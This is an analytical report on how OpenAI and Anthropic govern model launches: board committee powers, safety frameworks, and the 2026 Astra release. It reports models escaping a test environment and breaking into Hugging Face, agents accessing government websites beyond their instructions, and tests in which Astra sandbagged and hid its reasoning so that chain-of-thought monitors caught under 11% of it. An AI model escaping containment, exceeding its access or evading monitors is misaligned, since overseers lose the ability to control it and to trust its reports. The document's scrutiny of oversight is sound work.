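OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the hurried launch of GPT-4o. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were employees, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Six of the nine members, including Altman, therefore worked for the company whose launches they would review. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

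The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards, and one of its recommendations led to a change in its own membership. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, announced an independent board committee under Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer on it. The new committee could delay a release, "along with the full board", until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The wording left unclear whether the committee could act without the rest of the board, which included Altman.

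The attorneys general of California and Delaware later made the power more secure. According to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the company's plans, OpenAI proposed in December 2024 that its nonprofit parent should run charitable programmes and give up control of the AI business. Both attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI wanted an assurance that they would not object, for which they set conditions. Under the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose).

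Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly identical commitments.

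The committee already had this power before the California agreement, which states that the committee "has and will continue to have" it and refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. The attorneys general made the power harder to remove. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it.

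### Who can overrule whom

| | Role in a launch | Who appoints it | Who can set its decision aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Recommends | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership |
| Leadership (the chief executive or someone they designate) | Decides, and accepts any remaining risk | The company's board | The SSC |
| SSC | Reviews, and can halt the release | The Foundation's board | Not management; possibly the Foundation's full board |

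The SSC has a release veto, because the executives who want a launch cannot overrule it on their own. Altman has one vote among the Foundation's eleven directors. It is less clear whether a majority of those directors could reverse a halt. The Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring, gives "the Board" the power to reverse management's decisions and lets the committee only review decisions and demand information. But the 2025 agreements give the power to halt a release directly to the committee.

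The committee also has more discretion than a Boeing unit member, who applies a public standard. It can halt a model that meets every written threshold. This is useful because OpenAI writes the thresholds and, under some conditions, may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. But no outside standard obliges the committee to stop anything, so its members have to defend a refusal on their own judgement.

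The employees on the SAG do make a few decisions themselves. They approve the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm and, in doubtful cases, decide whether the framework applies to a model. The second power would have been useful in the dispute Mira Murati described over whether a model could skip review.

The weak point is the connection between the SAG and the SSC. SAG members see the test results early and know them well, but they send their recommendations to management. The SSC's directors can stop a launch, but under the framework they also get their reports from management. The framework doesn't require the chief executive to tell the SSC after rejecting the SAG's advice. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the SSC would have regular contact with the safety teams, so a worried employee may have a way to reach it. A rule requiring every rejected recommendation to go to the SSC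 would be more dependable.

### What the directors may consider

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance investors' financial interests against the company's public purpose. Under the 2025 agreements, however, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule covers decisions by SSC members. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, broadly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

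When directors make a safety decision, the mission rule removes revenue from D, the gain from launching on time in the first section's formula. A director who voted against a delay because it would reduce sales too much would breach the company's charter.

That rule is strong on paper but would be difficult to enforce. It applies to the board, whereas the chief executive or a designated executive makes the initial launch decision. A director may also sincerely believe that launching quickly serves the mission, because people will benefit from the new model or because the world is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. Nobody could easily prove that sales were the real reason. Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security issues.

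The Foundation has its own financial interest in the company. At the restructuring it held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain warned that this right could bias the committee towards speed. The rule forbids the directors to consider this financial interest on safety questions, though they all know how much money the Foundation could gain.

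### Two frameworks, with fines for breaking one

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, without withdrawing the first, the Preparedness Framework. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, whose fines also apply to a developer that fails to follow its own framework. OpenAI does not appear to face those fines for breaking a promise it makes only in the Preparedness Framework.

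| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
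| Models used only inside OpenAI | Includes agents that substantially advance the frontier | Includes some, for the risk that they evade oversight |
| Most dangerous capabilities | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it where it considers it warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek it |
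| Role of the SSC | Can review decisions and demand information | Receives material changes to the framework |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. That is fair on development and internal use, where the newer framework lacks the promise to halt work on the most dangerous models. In other respects it is broader, covering much smaller disasters and adding two kinds of risk. However, OpenAI expects to deal with manipulation mainly by monitoring models after release, which gives a pre-release reviewer little basis for blocking a launch over it. The frameworks also differ less on outside testing than they appear to, since OpenAI decides under both whether a model needs it.

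California can now enforce OpenAI's promise not to release a model with unacceptable remaining risk. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and the state would have to show that the company broke its own rule, not merely that it judged badly. A failure to publish a promised document would be easier to prove. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control.

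Neither framework sets a penalty for overriding the employees' advice. The newer one refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a launch. If management defied the SSC, the attorneys general could probably do more about it under the 2025 agreements than California could with a $1 million fine.

The committee may have less influence over the rules than OpenAI once planned. In 2024 the company promised an integrated framework with clear criteria for launches, which the committee would approve. Under the 2026 framework, OpenAI's legal department oversees changes, and the company presents the material ones to the committee "for oversight". The two texts may not refer to the same document, but if they do, the committee's planned role has shrunk from approving the launch criteria to being told about material changes to them.

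The Preparedness Framework was also out of date by September 2026. OpenAI had expected to revise it before any model reached the Critical level, but it rated its Astra model Critical on 1 September while the April 2025 version was still in force. That version describes a single OpenAI board and omits the committee's power to halt a release.

### What Kolter told the court

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model, and that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

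Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has stopped anything, since he chairs it and was under oath. An active nonprofit committee helped OpenAI's defence, so he had some reason to present its work favourably. But giving a false count of the delays would have been risky, because other directors and executives would have known about them.

The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A formal delay could be a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month hold on a major product. OpenAI also has not disclosed how many models the committee has reviewed, so it is hard to judge from two delays how strict the committee is.

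Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee's authority, because the delays mattered too little to argue over, or because the committee avoided asking for delays when it expected resistance. The most convincing evidence of a veto would be a delay that management opposed and had to accept, and Kolter's answer suggests that this had not happened by May 2026.

The informal delays may be better evidence of the committee's everyday influence than the formal ones. Directors can ask for more data without declaring a model unsafe, which exposes them to less criticism than a formal halt would. Kolter's account also suggests that at least some launches wait for the committee's final review. In those cases, management has to hurry to supply any missing evidence. With GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI fixed the launch date in advance, so reviewers with unfinished work would have had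 to ask for a postponement. Some of the informal delays may reflect slow paperwork rather than any particular worry about the model.

It is unclear whether every major launch needs the committee's approval. The California agreement calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published that contract. If the right doesn't cover each launch, OpenAI could release a model simply because busy directors did not object in time.

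### Two directors without a seat on the company's board

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who was not also on the company's board. The other nine had to put the mission first on safety questions and weigh investors' interests on most other questions, often with the same colleagues. The attorneys general required them to attend annual training on these duties. In 2025, Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles separate.

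Both agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the Foundation. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will now stay out of all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI.

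California's agreement called for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Under a strict reading, an existing director could have had to give up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI instead added a new person, so nine directors still serve on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by the company's critics, says the appointment met the requirement but calls it "the bare minimum".

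Christiano's vote could make a bigger difference on the committee than on the board. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still sat on both boards in September 2026. If they are the committee's other members, as in 2024, and a simple majority decides, Kolter previously needed two of their three votes to halt a release. With Christiano's support, he needs only one.

Some members also have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer, according to *Not For Private Gain*. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, he also holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. The shares give him a personal interest in OpenAI's growth, though neither tie shows that he would favour a particular launch.

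Investors also have some influence over the directors. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove members of the company's board, but no more than a third of them in any twelve months. A director who kept blocking launches could lose that seat, but would not automatically lose their Foundation seat. Kolter and Christiano are the committee members best placed to refuse a launch because they have no company seat to lose.

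### Part-time members and no known staff

The committee consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly to give out grants, and had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit's committee can halt the company's releases.

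Under the California agreement, the company must provide the Foundation with the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for its own analysts to rerun a disputed test or question the engineers. But the nine directors who also oversee the company would hold most of the votes on a contested request.

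The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on tests by people who work for management. Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees and receives the same information as the company's directors, but that would not have helped with the Indian test, because the directors didn't know about it either. The problem may persist, since Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

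*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times described the team that assessed catastrophic risks as disbanded in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even a reorganisation could affect the evidence the committee receives, because the committee has no known team of its own to fill a gap.

Outside testers could reduce this dependence. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their work would help the directors most if the directors could read it before a launch, unedited by management.

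### The critics, the company and the annual report

In September, before Christiano's appointment, the Not For Private Gain coalition assessed each of OpenAI's commitments. The coalition considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, but it still rated OpenAI "compliant" on the committee's power to halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony. It rated the company "potentially noncompliant" on the mission rule, because of its safety incidents, and on resources for the Foundation.

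OpenAI presents the arrangement as a working system. The OpenAI Foundation says the SSC governs safety and security "across all of OpenAI", and considers its own governance stronger when it includes people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and that this approach includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

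Both sides agree that the committee can halt a release and has delayed some, but the critics doubt that it has the staff and information to know when it should. This is the stronger objection, because a committee that doesn't hear about a danger will approve the launch however independent its members are. Christiano's expertise helps, but OpenAI could answer the objection better by disclosing who works for the committee and what its members see before a launch.

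This would naturally appear in the report on progress towards its mission that the agreements require OpenAI to publish at least once a year. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, and it appears not to have done so by early December, more than a month after the first anniversary of the restructuring. The California agreement sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it is not yet late.

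Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover when and how the committee has delayed releases, what staff and funding it has, and how it learns of incidents. It also raises the question of whether the committee's contractual rights will survive the stock market listing that OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner. The California agreement requires none of these details, so OpenAI could publish a compliant report without naming the two models the committee delayed.

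## OpenAI's Astra model: a slowed launch in August and September 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed a launch publicly, which it had not done with the two earlier launches that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) delayed. On 7 August it said that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyberattack capability. It released Astra 27 days later with the strongest cyber functions restricted. OpenAI published a lot about what it did in those weeks but very little about who made the decisions.

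### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a controlled environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI has not named. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model on the market, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, but not Astra.

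OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. For the test, the company had turned off the safeguards that protect its public products. It believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

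The harm came from testing, so a veto over launches would not have prevented it. OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case which could resume. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

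### From warning to release

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI paused all Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

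On 18 August OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold delayed a later product. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Its experts had asked the model to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and had supervised it without suggesting ideas. Astra broke into a test version of the browser after 29 hours and needed 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release, which had stronger protections. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards were good enough to launch.

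OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, first to business customers in Daybreak, its cyber defence programme. A version for paying ChatGPT subscribers was to follow. Both versions blocked the most advanced cyber functions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Forlini reports that a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, had full access.

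### Who decided

OpenAI's announcements attribute almost every decision to "we." Only the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, identifies decision-makers, and it does so only for the launch decision.

| Date | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Pause some training for two weeks | OpenAI has not said |
| 6 August | Treat Astra as possibly Critical | OpenAI has not said, but it cited tests and expert assessments |
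| 28 August | Restart the large training run | OpenAI has not said |
| Announced 1 September | Rate Astra Critical | OpenAI has not said |
| By 3 September | Accept the safeguards for a public launch | "OpenAI leadership", after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) |

The SAG probably advised on the Critical rating too. When OpenAI released two smaller models on 22 September, it said the group had recommended rating them below Critical. But OpenAI has not published the group's recommendation on Astra or its date, so outsiders cannot tell whether the SAG asked for more time, stronger safeguards or a narrower release before it agreed.

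The SSC can halt a release, but OpenAI did not mention the committee in any of its three announcements before the launch or in the system card's description of the launch decision. The committee may still have reviewed Astra, since its chair testified in May about final reviews of earlier models. If it did, the public doesn't know what it saw or whether it asked for a delay.

The government does not appear to have ordered the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that officials looked at Astra before the launch and asked for no changes. The Next Web points out that the review was voluntary and that OpenAI did not need the officials' approval to launch.

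There is no public evidence that an employee refused to approve Astra, but employees may have influenced the company by leaving. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists several recent departures, including that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, but does not give the reasons for them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, the threat of resignations helped slow the launch, much as a veto would have.

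Employees did gain one new power, which is to pause work over a security alarm. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They are therefore expected to stop even if they are still unsure, whereas GPT-4o's launch date was fixed. The rule covers training and testing, where a false alarm may delay work by a few hours, but not launches.

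### What the delay cost

OpenAI said its security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. A spokesperson told reporters that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", and Sam Altman said it had taken longer than hoped. Because OpenAI had not announced a launch date, outsiders cannot measure the delay.

OpenAI's most specific cost figure is for monitoring, which it estimated takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, so for every $100 OpenAI spends running a monitored model, monitoring adds about $20. The proportion varies a lot between tasks and does not apply to OpenAI's whole computing bill. OpenAI now also monitors customers' use of Astra when the model uses tools, which it says requires significant compute. Unlike the two-week pause, this expense will continue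 for as long as the monitoring does.

Testing was probably much cheaper. OpenAI spent the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, on one part of its automated search for ways around the safeguards. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost about $400,000. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

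Lost sales could easily exceed all of this. In the first section's example, a week's delay deferred $259 million of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI also restricted a product line it wanted to expand. Forlini reports that the company regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

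### The evidence for release

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested largely on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests designed to get around its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked an off-limits target planted in very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or restriction in office tasks | 64% | 19% |
| Received a flag for severe misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

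OpenAI ran the first three tests without the extra safeguards used in its public products, so the complete system should do better. It also hired four outside companies to look for ways around those safeguards, and none found a way that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

These are large improvements, but Sol is a weak baseline because it had just taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. Astra is also much better at cyberattacks than Sol, so each failure could do more damage, and Astra could be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often.

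A low rate of severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling monitoring systems, can also produce many incidents in a widely used product. The simulation covered 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given its coding assistant, and 34 of Astra's results, or about one in 1,600, were flagged as severe. At that rate, a million similar tasks a day would produce about 630 flags. OpenAI cautions that public use differs from its employees' work, so the real number could be higher or lower.

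The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a less reassuring result. It simulated difficult cyber exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside parties in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. It took none in OpenAI's own test with planted targets. Together, these results suggest that Astra's restraint depends heavily on the situation and the instructions. Astra often suspected that the institute's exercises were simulated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

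Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was one of the groups best placed to check the safeguards OpenAI had spent several weeks strengthening, but it had only three days with a nearly final version of Astra. It found little misbehaviour but did not consider this substantial evidence that the model was safe. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did, Astra had written that it might be in a test.

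OpenAI published the system card on the day of the launch, whereas it had published GPT-4o's 87 days after launch. Outside experts who had not taken part in the tests still could not challenge the evidence before customers had the model.

### Harder to monitor than its predecessor

OpenAI admitted in *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Like other recent models, Astra writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it acts, and OpenAI's monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. Astra writes less of it than Sol, reveals less in it and has more control over what it says. When testers told the models how to write their reasoning, for example in alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length samples and Sol in 16.1%.

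OpenAI also told the models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this on its own initiative, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This is a serious problem for safety reviewers because they judge how dangerous a model is partly from its test scores, and a model that hid its abilities might never reach a threshold.

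OpenAI found these weaknesses mostly by instructing Astra to evade monitoring, and it has not reported that the model deliberately underperformed without being told to. Monitors that could also see the model's actions caught every attack on the planted targets. But the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which could see both reasoning and actions, caught almost none of either model's deliberate failures in the test of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI argues that a model's good behaviour is the main protection and monitoring is secondary, and that Astra behaves better than Sol.

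But part of the evidence for better behaviour comes from the same kind of monitoring. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the model's chain of thought. Severe flags could therefore have fallen partly because Astra's chain of thought revealed less. The test with planted targets is stronger evidence because it counted what the model did.

According to Android Authority, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that models are getting harder to monitor as they improve. OpenAI says it won't let monitoring get worse beyond "a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that models behave well. It has not published that limit, so an employee who thinks the next model is too hard to monitor has no agreed number to cite.

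### Did the threshold or the break-in cause the delay?

On a favourable reading, OpenAI slowed a valuable product because of a written threshold. The company first published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, long before any of its models came near the Critical level. OpenAI told the public within a day of finding that Astra might have reached that level. It then extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, a step it attributes specifically to that finding. It also restricted functions that it could have sold.

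The Critical rating supports this reading, because OpenAI could have argued for a lower one. The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened" systems, and OpenAI's experts described successes against one browser and one operating system. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A company trying to avoid its own rule could have used that result to rate the model High.

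A more sceptical reading is that management chose a short delay because of a public embarrassment. Dalton described the research slowdown before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra, and the company dates the two-week training pause from the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But two weeks later, when explaining Astra's delay, a spokesperson said that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company had then taken extra time for safety.

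OpenAI also wrote the standard for the Critical level while applying it. Its framework calls for halting development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but did not define those safeguards in advance. OpenAI announced the first controls on the day of the warning and continued some Astra work under them. By 18 August it was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Sixteen days later it launched Astra, after its own leadership had judged the safeguards sufficient.

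The company had other reasons to wait. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that members of Congress were pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI was also preparing for an expected share offering. It was being closely watched for a second incident, which would have done it serious harm, so q and P, as defined in the first section, were both unusually high. Even a company that cared only about its own interests might have delayed.

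The break-in explains the training pause better than the threshold does, because the pause came first. The threshold better explains the wider monitoring of Astra, and probably the restrictions on its cyber functions. How the two contributed to the launch date is unclear. The break-in may also have strengthened the threshold's effect, since a written rule is harder to ignore just after an accident of the kind it was meant to prevent.

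### Evidence that would settle it

OpenAI's internal launch schedule would be the most useful evidence of how much the Critical finding delayed Astra. If on 5 August, with the training pause already under way, OpenAI planned to launch in mid-August, the move to 3 September was mostly due to the finding. If the plan was already early September, the threshold changed the safeguards but delayed the launch little or not at all.

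The SAG's recommendations and their dates would show whether the reviewers influenced the timing. If the group asked for more testing and the launch was delayed even though management wanted to keep the original date, that would be strong evidence that the framework gave reviewers some power. A recommendation written after management had chosen the date would suggest the opposite. It would also help to know whether OpenAI defined adequate safeguards before it saw the test results, and whether any safeguard failure delayed the launch.

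On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its own researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model was more persistent in completing tasks but did not stay within their scope. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

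OpenAI made this announcement the day before its annual conference for software developers, when a new model would have been especially welcome. The timing is some evidence that it was willing to stop. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost less by waiting than it had in August. The decision also followed another embarrassment. The week before, OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

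GPT-6.1 is the clearest public case of employees' objections holding back an OpenAI model. It is weaker evidence about the Critical threshold, because OpenAI had already released one model at that level and the objection concerned the new model's behaviour. In the statement NPR carried, Jain did not say who sets the bar or whether any executive had wanted to launch the model anyway.

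## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the limits on Claude Mythos

OpenAI has not disclosed who decided that GPT-6.1 Astra was unfit for release. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) share such judgements. But the RSO is not publicly known to have stopped a launch. Anthropic's best-known restriction on a model, the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, dealt with a danger for which the RSP sets no threshold.

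### What the officer can decide

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy and handles reports of breaches. The officer also decides what the policy means in doubtful cases, and could use that power to bring a model or customer contract under review when colleagues would prefer to treat it as exempt.

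The RSO makes the most important decision jointly with the chief executive. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Staff draft the report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it are acceptable.

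The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two, and Anthropic has not published a rule requiring a launch to wait until they agree. The policy also does not specify who appoints the RSO, how long they serve, or who may remove them. By contrast, members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have one-year terms.

Anthropic also doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. However, the policy sets out the joint approval only for Risk Reports. The RSO's duty to approve "relevant" deployments may cover launches between reports, but the policy does not define the term.

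### A co-founder who also builds the models

The two people known to have held the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are both co-founders of Anthropic. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Kaplan would succeed McCandlish. As chief science officer, Kaplan had a leading part in developing the models whose release he would judge.

This has advantages. Kaplan knows the models well, and a chief executive would find it harder to ignore a fellow founder than an ordinary employee. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), all seven co-founders are initially members of the company that holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A founder who refused a launch would risk friendships and money, but probably not a career. A founder may therefore be more willing to refuse than a Boeing unit member whose manager could rank them for a layoff.

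The arrangement is weaker on independence. A chief science officer who delays a model holds up his own researchers' work, and a founder has a great deal of wealth tied to the company's success. Shared assumptions may be a bigger problem than money. Boeing's unit members trusted their colleagues' assumptions about pilots, and a research leader who has spent months improving a model could be just as ready to accept his team's explanation of an odd test result. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of Europe's independent verification engineers.

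Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report. In version 3.4, the company promises to seek "comprehensive internal feedback" but does not specify that it must come from people who did not write the report.

### What the board and the Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of Anthropic's directors and can also remove them. According to Anthropic, the existing trustees choose new ones and have appointed Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.

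The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report and then "promptly" send it to both bodies, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required them to share a decision to deploy a model with both bodies before going ahead, which gave directors at least a short time to object before customers got the model.

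The exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve any report that relies heavily on the risk other developers create anyway. This is a real check on the excuse that a competitor would do the same. But the executives' staff write the report, and they can avoid the extra approval by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms, so an error in that conclusion can change who decides.

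In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and argues that it should at least request one next time.

The policy does not let the Trust halt a release, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt one at OpenAI. If the trustees strongly objected to a launch, they could replace directors, and the new board could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That is a serious threat over months, but a clumsy way to stop a launch only days away. Sharma reports that the board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety, and asks how management, the board and the Trust would settle a disagreement.

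The Trust may also be less secure than it looks. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but considers it a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

Even on safety questions, Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. They can therefore openly count lost revenue as a reason against delaying a launch, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do. Neither rule would be easy to enforce, but Anthropic's trustees have less to gain from a launch than the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the business it oversees.

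### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Version 2.2 described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It set capability thresholds and linked them to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), standards for preventing misuse and theft. If a model needed the ASL-3 standard and Anthropic could not meet it immediately, the policy laid out a sequence of steps.

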